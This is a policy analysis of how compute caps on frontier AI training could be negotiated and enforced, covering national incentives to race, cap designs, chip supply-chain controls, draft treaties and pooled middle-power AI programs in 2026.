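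The clearest complaints about a freeze came from companies. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and other European firms accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance. TMTPost's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* ("Europeans question whether US firms' proposal to slow AI development is 'self-interested'") quotes Mistral as saying that some leading companies were promoting rules that favored themselves and held back competitors. It attributes similar doubts to unnamed people in European governments.

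Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also told CNBC that the company wouldn't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). But he was already urging Europe to hurry before the calls for a slowdown. In May he told French lawmakers that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a real share of AI's economic value or became a customer of American and Chinese suppliers (French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*). In October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Mensch's deadline is about market competition, and Mistral profits if European governments believe it.

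Governments would be embarrassed to admit that they fund AI models to escape a safety treaty, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't have this motive. They also haven't had much to anticipate, since Washington and Beijing began talking only in September and aren't negotiating a cap. If the two governments do start to negotiate one, a rush of new programs timed to beat it would be much better evidence of the motive than anything that has happened so far.

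### Which cap would each country refuse?

Whether a cap freezes the ranking depends on its terms. Suppose the United States holds 75 units of AI computing power, China 15 and a middle power 2. The American and Chinese figures follow the UN panel's estimate of their shares. Without an agreement, suppose that in three years the United States would have 4 times its current computing power, China 6 times and the middle power 8 times. These growth rates are invented, but they reflect the assumption that the smaller programs are catching up.

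The table shows how much computing power each could hold under three designs and, in brackets, the share of its planned computing power it would give up.

| Design | United States | China | Middle power | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings today | 75 | 15 | 2 | |
| No agreement, after three years | 300 | 90 | 16 | |
| Equal limit of 75 | 75 (75%) | 75 (17%) | 16 (0%) | United States |
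| Everyone stays at today's holdings | 75 (75%) | 15 (83%) | 2 (88%) | China and the middle power |
| Equal limit of 10, with shared access | 10 (97%) | 10 (89%) | 10 (38%) | United States, perhaps China |

An equal limit of 75 requires the middle power to give up nothing and lets China catch up with the United States. American negotiators would see it as giving up their lead in exchange for safety alone, and would probably agree only if they thought the danger was severe.

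A limit proportional to current holdings is the design that freezes countries' relative positions. Without an agreement, the American advantage over the middle power would fall from about 38 to 1 to about 19 to 1, but the limit would keep it at about 38 to 1. The fastest-growing countries would give up the largest share of what they plan to build, so this design gives them the strongest reason to build before it takes effect.

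Drafters could also compromise, as they did in 1922. A 5:3 ratio would allow China 45 units if the United States stayed at 75. China would give up half of its planned computing power but would have 60% as much as the United States instead of 30%. Like Japan, it would be in a stronger position relative to the United States than without a treaty, but might still resent its lower number.

Any proportional limit also leads to an argument about how to count computing power. The UN panel's figures give the United States five times as much as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much, which would cut China's allowance in this example from 15 units to about 8. Counting only the chips each country makes would cut the allowance to 3 units, since Mahmood puts China's production of AI computing power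 at about 4% of America's.

The leading country can also try to improve its position before a limit is set. According to Mahmood, some American policymakers think that tighter export controls would persuade China to accept a deal soon rather than a worse one later. China could just as well wait until it had more chips.

Under the low limit, every party can use the best permitted models on equal terms. The middle power gives up 6 of its planned 16 units and gets access that it can't count on today. The United States gives up almost everything it planned, and China gives up nearly as much but gets equality with the United States. The design fails for the middle power if it doesn't trust the promise of access. In the earlier example, a government that is certain a freeze is coming builds first unless it thinks the chance of losing access is below about 17%. After June 2026, a promise that a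 future American president could withdraw within a day might not convince many governments that the risk is that low. Letting each country keep a copy of the shared models on its own computers would be more reassuring but would make the models easier to steal.

### Does a cap cost a trailing country anything?

A cap at the frontier wouldn't restrict most national programs for years, and it would stop the leaders from advancing while everyone else caught up. On this view, middle powers should be among the strongest supporters of a cap, and those that resist one have misjudged their interests.

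Winter-Levy's analysis supports part of this reply. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives, such as models anyone can download, the "frontier premium." In the analysis's most dangerous scenario for middle powers, the frontier moves fast and the premium is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access. A cap on the leaders would slow the frontier and probably shrink the premium. If American models were only slightly better than the alternatives, losing them for 18 days, or for good, would matter much less.

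The reply is weaker for other kinds of cap. A limit at 10^24 would stop several middle powers from repeating training runs they have done, and a freeze on chip holdings would stop small programs from growing. Leaders could also keep advantages that a cap doesn't affect. Parrack thinks the United States could tolerate a slowdown because companies could limit the computing power they use for research and still run their existing models on the rest. The American advantage over China would then come mostly from the number of chips running AI, and a middle power with 2% of the total would be even further behind on that measure.

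Some trailing countries also want to rank higher, so protection from the leaders wouldn't satisfy them. At the G7 summit, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that the group should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first, according to Newsday. An equal cap would allow that, while a freeze at today's holdings would keep China second.

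## Can control of the chip supply make the number of programs matter less?

A government that refuses a compute cap still needs AI chips to exceed it, and no country can make the best ones by itself. A few companies in a few countries supply nearly all of them. If those countries withheld chips from every country outside an agreement, they might be able to limit AI development even if some governments with programs refused to join.

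### How companies make an AI chip

American companies design the vast majority of AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those. But Nvidia doesn't own the factories that make them.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, with lithography machines that project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors.

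Most chip designers send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that most AI chips came from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers and chemicals.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the processor.

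A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint if so few firms or states control it that they can deny it to others. The chip supply chain has tighter chokepoints than the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip chain have one to three companies. The best AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 chips, so governments could restrict them without restricting the chips in phones or cars.

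A country outside the coalition needs every step of the chip supply chain, so the coalition could block new chips by fully controlling just one. Lithography looks like the easiest step to control because it involves a single company, ASML, but a factory that already has ASML's machines can keep producing for years without buying another. To stop deliveries of finished chips this year, the coalition needs the governments with authority over Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

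### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI combines training limits with control of chips. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern it. The council could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. The council could invite other treaty members to its debates or add them to the council, but the drafters wanted few governments to have a say in rule changes so that these could happen quickly.

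Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster on its territory more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. It would put those chips in declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. Large data centers would stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared site, but their owners would keep the chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used.

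Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can produce chips for much longer. A country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. So even a sale of equipment between two members would need both American and Chinese approval.

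This makes the right to own and make AI chips a reason to join. MIRI suggested further incentives in a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and richer members could help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders could face import bans on their AI services.

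The reward would suit some national programs much better than others. A government that wants to run existing models for its hospitals and schools could do that as a member. But the draft would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs, so Swiss universities would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train another model like the smaller Apertus. A government that wanted to catch up with the leaders would have to give up its main goal to get the chips.

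Besides restricting trade, coalition members would respond to a dangerous project, inside or outside the treaty, with sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralize its large clusters, and would still face these measures afterwards if it raced toward superintelligence. The draft therefore reduces the need for outsiders' consent partly by accepting the risk of conflict with them.

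### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal borrows a rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI. Countries that didn't comply could not import large quantities of the best AI chips until they did.

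Governments would build up to this in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors check chips at random.
3. New chips must have security features built in, such as a way to verify their location.
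4. Suppliers withhold the best chips from countries that don't take part in the agency.

Belfield thinks only five suppliers need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would have reasons to participate besides their alliances with Washington. A government that regulates its own AI companies doesn't want another country to attract them with looser rules, as a tax haven attracts money, and it has little reason to sell chips to such a country.

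Belfield's agreement would restrict a national program much less than MIRI's would. France could train as large a model as it could afford, provided it regulated the work and accepted monitoring. That should make the agreement easier to join, but it would enforce safety rules without stopping the frontier from advancing. MIRI's design requires China as a co-leader, while Belfield expects the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China.

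### What could outsiders still do?

MIRI lists many ways in which countries outside its treaty could cause trouble, even if most of them never tried to build a superintelligence:

- Outsiders cost money to watch. This discourages small countries from joining early, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the bill.
- A member could secretly move research to an outside country.
- Researchers could move too. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could help an outside program a lot.
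- An outsider could make a dash for superintelligence. Members with their own chips might doubt that anyone could stop it, and join the race.
- Even a model that isn't a superintelligence could be more capable than anything available inside the coalition, and more dangerous to run.
- Outsiders could develop better algorithms and chips, so that smaller clusters become dangerous. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.
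- Companies free of the treaty's costs could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out.

The draft addresses some of these problems. Members would forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. But someone who has already left may not care about their home country's law. MIRI's main reply is that many of the problems disappear if outsiders don't have the chips.

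### How far do existing chips go?

Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its maximum, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then need

10^24 / (1,000 × 3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29 days

to reach MIRI's ban on training. The table gives the time for clusters of other sizes, assuming that all the chips work on one run.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
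|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the most MIRI would leave unmonitored | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 79,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 37 days |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 11 hours | 4 days |

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. They assume a faster training rate, which would cut the time from 29 days to about 12. They are confident that governments could find data centers with 100,000 chips and fairly confident about those with 10,000, but say it is unclear whether governments could find those with 1,000. So a cluster that could exceed a 10^24 cap within a month might escape notice, but one that could exceed a 10^26 cap as quickly would be hard to hide.

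The figure of 79,000 comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for the combined computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. Those chips are spread over six countries, and connections between distant sites are too slow for them to train a model together efficiently.

But 79,000 is also much too low. The same chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the G7 and China together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total above 15 million. If the six countries had the same share of that larger total, they would have about 850,000, enough to reach 10^26 in under four days.

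Withholding future chips does not affect the chips already sold. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Even if a coalition found 99% of the 20 million, the remaining 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks if somebody gathered them in one place. This is why MIRI's draft starts with locating existing chips.

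American control of the companies that own the chips would help make the number of programs matter less. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Washington could forbid them to host large training runs in any of their data centers, including those abroad. A foreign government that wanted to use the chips anyway would have to seize them.

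### Would old chips become useless?

Belfield argues that countries can't stockpile advanced chips for long, because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months. MIRI also expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips break and become outdated.

The threat of obsolescence works well when the frontier is moving, because a company with old chips falls behind competitors with new ones and so needs a supplier. But a cap that holds the leaders in place removes much of that pressure. A 2025 chip will do as many operations in 2030 as it does now, so exceeding a fixed cap will take the same number of chips. A program outside the agreement may pay more for electricity, but it doesn't need to match the world's newest cluster to break the limit.

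If a country can't buy more chips, breakage may shrink its stock only slowly. Suppose it has 79,000 chips and loses 20% of them every year, a rate invented for illustration. After five years it would have about 26,000 chips and could reach 10^26 operations in just under four months. Its stock would take almost 20 years to fall to 1,000 chips, which could still reach 10^24 operations in a month. Better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful in the meantime.

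Denying chips is much better at stopping a country that hasn't bought them yet than one that has. MIRI recognizes this and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the coalition. It expects dependence on trade with the United States or China to persuade most of them, with sanctions as a fallback.

The number of such countries is likely to grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of large data center projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. At roughly 700,000 H100s per gigawatt, that would be about 17 million H100s, as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Developers may not build all of it, and American companies will use some of what they do build. But every chip delivered to these countries weakens a later threat to cut off their supply.

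### The suppliers become necessary parties

A cap at 10^26 operations today needs agreement from only the United States and China. If they relied on denying chips to everyone else, they would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. That would raise the number of pairs of governments from one to 15, but the number of governments needed would no longer grow each time another country without its own chips started a program.

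Some supplier countries could undermine the controls more than others. If the Netherlands sold lithography machines to an outside country, the buyer would need years to learn to use them. South Korea could do more damage quickly, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory and already owns ASML machines. Taiwan could do the most, since TSMC already makes most of the world's AI chips.

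MIRI's draft treaty would require a lot of these governments but give them little say, since none of them would start with a seat on the council. China or the United States could veto a Dutch sale of lithography machines to Taiwan or South Korea. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which ASML and TSMC rely on to stay ahead of their competitors. Scher and colleagues expect that states with special leverage over AI might join the council, but every member would have a veto, so each addition would make it harder for the council to act.

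China would also object to Taiwan signing as a state, because it considers Taiwan part of its territory. The drafters point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement for chips could settle the legal question, but Taiwan would find it much harder to accept a Chinese veto over the equipment its most important company can buy.

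Japan and South Korea both supply chips and have national AI programs. Experts in South Korea have suggested using the country's place in the supply chain to protect its access to AI. A supplier could agree to cooperate only if its own laboratories got a higher training limit, and other countries with programs would probably ask for the same.

### Pax Silica

Many of the governments that a chip coalition would need are already cooperating. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips on a large scale in October 2022, and allies including Japan and the Netherlands later added their own controls. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an AI supply chain partnership with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

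Pax Silica grew quickly. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands had also joined by then (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), and 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity at that month's summit. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the membership at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call the partnership non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

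On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed the more specific San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure in AI supply chains, and promised to work together to protect them. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

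The Netherlands and Taiwan are missing from that list, although they control the two tightest chokepoints. Both belong to the wider partnership and may already protect their technology under their own laws, so their absence doesn't mean they would refuse a chip agreement. But the most specific Pax Silica commitment lacks two of Belfield's five suppliers.

Four of the signatories (India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) have national AI programs, which is some evidence that governments can build their own models and still cooperate on controlling the supply chain. However, the declaration requires little of them. It concerns theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, and The Hitavada reports no limit on what the signatories themselves may train. They have promised to help keep technology from others, which is easier than accepting a cap on their own training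 in order to receive it.

Pax Silica could become the basis for Belfield's agreement, which can begin without China, but it is a poor starting point for MIRI's. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. To carry out MIRI's plan, the United States would have to make China joint head of a system much like the one it now uses against China. It would also have to let China buy American chips, since members' purchases have a presumption of approval. That would be a large concession, and perhaps the most valuable one Washington could offer Beijing in exchange for a cap.

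### China's own supply chain

China is trying to replicate every step of the chip supply chain, and Huawei already designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in the Chinese market. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that progress was slow because modern chips are so complex. In 2024, Belfield thought an independent supply chain was years, if not decades, away. Mahmood's more recent figure of 4% of American production suggests that China is still far behind.

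Smuggling has been a faster route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power and enough to perform 10^26 operations in about four days. Some of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling isn't the only possible reason for this gap. Still, Belfield's 2024 judgment that diversion was relatively small and insignificant now looks too optimistic.

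Smuggling chips into China is also easier to sustain than smuggling them into a small country, because China has more money, more companies and more trade in which to hide them. The difference is smaller under a low cap, because an outsider needs only 1,000 chips to break a limit of 10^24.

Chinese chipmakers could undermine Belfield's agreement without matching TSMC, by supplying countries that the coalition has refused. Even a small share of Chinese production could equip a cluster of a few thousand chips. A coalition without China would lose leverage over other countries as Chinese output grew, unless China had its own reasons not to sell. MIRI's design avoids this problem by including China, but that makes China's consent as necessary as it would be without chip controls.

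### Could pressure lead to more programs?

Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would encourage smuggling, national supply chains and algorithms that need less computing power. The agreement could also seem unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does to some countries. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent new conditions on their imports.

A threat to withhold chips could lead governments to promise more money for national AI, as several did after the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would also give governments a reason to fill their data centers before the register opened, as Japan finished the *Mutsu* before the naval conference. A country could improve its bargaining position this way without training a large model.

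Whether pressure stops a program or speeds it up probably depends on what else the country needs from the suppliers. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test and largely cut India off from their exports until 2008, but India built a bomb anyway. The United States also pressed South Korea in the 1970s, and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s, to abandon work that could have led to nuclear weapons, and both gave way. They relied on Washington for their defense as well as for nuclear supplies, so losing American support would have hurt them far more than the programs could have helped them.

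## Would one shared program be easier to include than many national ones?

Governments that want AI nobody else can switch off, but can't afford to build it alone, could build it together. Several groups have proposed that middle powers pool their money, chips and researchers in one frontier program. European Commission President von der Leyen has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a design for one. If a shared program replaced half a dozen national ones, treaty negotiators would have fewer parties to satisfy, though the shared program might be much stronger than any of those it replaced.

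### The Oxford Martin blueprint

In November 2025 the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford published a blueprint for such a program. Abecassis wrote it with 28 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now works mainly on AI safety.

Their economic argument is that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same for a small country as for a large one. Six countries that each train their own model therefore pay that fixed cost six times. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the most expensive computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 and 1.9 times a year, respectively. They cover one run and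 one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year.

The blueprint's case that middle powers have the resources is uneven. It relies on five European "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. The EU only invited bids in late July 2026, for seven sites (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). It offered €10 billion and hoped to attract €20 billion more from private investors. Few of the sites are likely to be running by the end of 2027, and the chips will mostly come from American companies.

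The blueprint also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 would include a French researcher at a Californian laboratory, so the figure measures how many people a program could try to recruit. Many of them already have very well-paid jobs.

The program would have a few core sites, rather than one in each member country, so that researchers could work together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and could receive licensing rights in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the laboratory day to day under government oversight, because Abecassis and colleagues think long searches for consensus have slowed some earlier international projects.

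They also expect joint capability to strengthen the members' bargaining power, help stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone, and make members "more credible rule-makers rather than simply rule-takers". They think the program could do this without leading the world. They argue from the logic of bargaining and don't test the claim against past negotiations.

### A $500 billion version

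Just after Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that it would cost middle powers a total of about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier and stay there.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centers | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
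| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The blueprint's leading run and leading cluster for each year from 2025 to 2028 add up to about $51 billion, a tenth of Leicht's estimate. Unlike the blueprint's figure, Leicht's includes the experiments behind each model and salaries, which the project must pay in cash because it can't offer shares likely to soar in value. Kaplan's account of how much computing power research uses suggests that Leicht's approach is closer to the true cost of staying at the frontier. Leicht warns that the chip and data center numbers could be off by a lot, but is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

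Leicht doubts that governments will pay. A large coalition could manage the sum, which Leicht compares to the special debt packages Germany has taken on. But cabinets would have to stake their budgets and careers on a technical bet they still consider speculative, while voters may be turning against AI. Washington could also tempt members away one at a time with data center investments and exemptions from export controls. Leicht therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely core.

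Leicht sees little sense in a cheaper version because importing American models costs far less than building a rival, and a second-rate model wouldn't replace them if they became unavailable. Abecassis and colleagues, however, think even a program that fell short would leave its members with useful staff, data and infrastructure. A program's size also matters for treaties. Even if each of Leicht's 3 million chips were no better than an H100, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about a day. A program cheap enough for small governments to afford comfortably would probably not threaten a cap at the frontier.

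### Fewer parties, or a stronger one?

Suppose that the six middle powers known to have trained models with more than 10^24 operations (France, Canada, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea) merged their programs. As before, assume that each government independently accepts a given text with probability 0.9, and that a cap needs the consent of everyone it binds. With separate programs, a cap at 10^24 needs the consent of eight governments, and a cap at 10^26 needs only that of the United States and China. If the merged program were strong enough to reach the frontier, both caps would need its consent.

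| How the six are organized | Chance of a deal at 10^24 | Chance of a deal at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate programs | 43% | 81% |
| One program, any four members can decide | 80% | 80% |
| One program, all six must agree | 43% | 43% |

Merging the programs helps with the low cap only if the members can outvote each other. If each keeps a veto, negotiators face one delegation but still need six governments' consent. For a cap at the frontier, merging never helps in this example, and it does a lot of harm if the members must decide unanimously.

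A stronger program might also make its members less willing to stop. If each member accepted a text with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the chance of a deal would be 44% even when any four could decide. That is about the same as with six weak programs at the low cap, and about half the chance at the high cap without a merger.

A merger could also give the members a veto that none of them had separately. If a treaty takes effect only when countries with 88% of the world's AI computing power have joined, a country with 2% can't block it alone, but a bloc with 13% can. If talks failed, the merged program would also be a third serious competitor in the race, and adding a third competitor made a catastrophe much more likely in Gan's model of racing laboratories.

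Leicht's plan would also make controls on the chip supply harder to use. To stop Washington from cutting off its chips, the coalition would threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines and perhaps Korean memory. Belfield's agreement would rely on those same supplies to bring countries into a safety regime. If the coalition had committed them to protecting its own frontier program, it could hardly use them to restrain other countries' programs.

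### How long does the EU take to agree with itself?

The EU is the best existing example of many governments negotiating as one. In trade, the Commission negotiates for all 27 member states under a mandate they give it. The governments then usually approve the result by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention in a similar way and signed it for the EU in September 2024, less than two years after getting its mandate.

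A bloc can also accept one limit and divide it up later. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the EU's 15 members took on a joint cut of 8% in their greenhouse gas emissions. Six months later they agreed how to divide it. Luxembourg would cut its emissions by 28%, while Portugal could increase its own by 27%. An EU allowance for AI training could work similarly, and the United States and China wouldn't need to follow how France and Poland settled their shares.

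Concluding a treaty with the EU is much harder when the treaty goes beyond the EU's own powers, because every member state must then ratify it. The EU and Canada began trade talks in 2009 and finished them in 2014. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with 3.6 million people, held up the signing until it won assurances. Most of the deal has applied provisionally since 2017, but about ten member states still hadn't ratified it by 2025.

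The EU would probably struggle to speak with one voice on a compute cap, since national security remains each member's own responsibility and the largest models have military uses. It has never done so on nuclear weapons. Britain and France were both members in 1996 and negotiated the test ban as separate powers.

The EU takes a while even to decide to spend money on AI. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the bidding more than 17 months later. At the rate given by the UN panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle would have doubled two to four times in that time.

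### Did shared projects end national ones?

A shared program reduces the number of parties to an agreement only if its members close their own programs. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN and Airbus as precedents for cooperation, and the uranium-enrichment company Urenco is a useful third case. Members of these ventures ended their national projects in some fields and continued them in others.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 and kept building accelerators at home. West Germany established its own laboratory, DESY, in 1959 and ran large colliders there until 2007. Britain closed its two national accelerators in 1977 and 1978, partly to pay for its share of a much bigger machine at CERN. So rising costs pushed one member to give up its national accelerators, but only more than 20 years after CERN was founded.

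France and West Germany started Airbus in 1970, and Britain's state-owned aircraft maker became a partner in 1979. None of the three countries has since launched its own large airliner to compete with it. But France left a joint European fighter jet project in 1985 to build the Rafale alone, while Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain went on to build the Eurofighter.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, through what became Urenco. They merged their centrifuge work, but each ended up with a plant on its own soil. West Germany also kept developing a different enrichment method, which it agreed in 1975 to sell to Brazil. In the same decade, A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment program. The joint project thus helped Pakistan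 become a nuclear power, and Pakistan later blocked talks on fissile material.

The contrast between airliners and fighters is the most useful for AI. Governments gave up national projects when the product was commercial and too expensive for one country, but were less willing to do so when they wanted to control the product in a war. The June cut-off made leaders talk about AI models more as they talk about fighters.

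A shared laboratory may create new national companies. The EU's planned Frontier AI Initiative is meant to hand its projects over to industry when "private capital can take over", according to the Centre for Future Generations.

### What governments had paid for by December 2026

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The states will contribute time on public supercomputers, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of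 over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

That is roughly 1/400 of Leicht's budget. Of the seven states, only France has a national program known to have trained a model with more than 10^24 operations, and Mistral is still operating. EFAI therefore doesn't reduce the number of countries that a low cap would bind, and it gives six more governments a stake in a laboratory.

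In a separate EU project, the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build a model that covers all 24 EU languages. The competition required a model with more than 400 billion parameters. Mistral Large 3 is already larger than that, so meeting the size requirement doesn't guarantee a frontier model.

Canada moved closer to these efforts at its summit with the EU in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. It joined the EU's supercomputing partnership, which will let Canadian researchers and businesses use JUPITER in Germany, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders also promised to work together on the technology behind AI, from computing infrastructure to models. Canada is to become the EU's first "associate member", but the two sides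 have yet to work out what that means.

Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, counted only three technology items between the two that had got past the proposal stage: the supercomputing partnership, a digital trade agreement and a pact between competition authorities. None of them creates a joint laboratory. Europe and Canada also plan to work toward recognizing each other's AI safety assessments. That could eventually matter more to a treaty than the supercomputers, since parties to a cap would need to trust each other's tests.

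Canada also kept investing at home. On the summit's first day, it announced that it would take a stake in Cohere, and it is building its own public supercomputer under a C$890 million program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would be open to linking the supercomputer to the European network.

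AI companies are merging faster than governments are combining their programs. Cohere is in effect taking over Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known AI developer. Canada and Germany have both announced support for the combined company and investment in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit AI safety laboratory, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The merger leaves one developer instead of two, but it gives both governments a reason to protect that developer. Germany is also backing EFAI.

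### Could a shared program promise to stop?

A shared program's founding treaty could forbid it to train above any limit that the United States and China both later accepted and let outsiders verify. Urenco is a partial precedent. Its founding treaty barred the joint plants from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs and required international safeguards, several years before West Germany and the Netherlands ratified the NPT.

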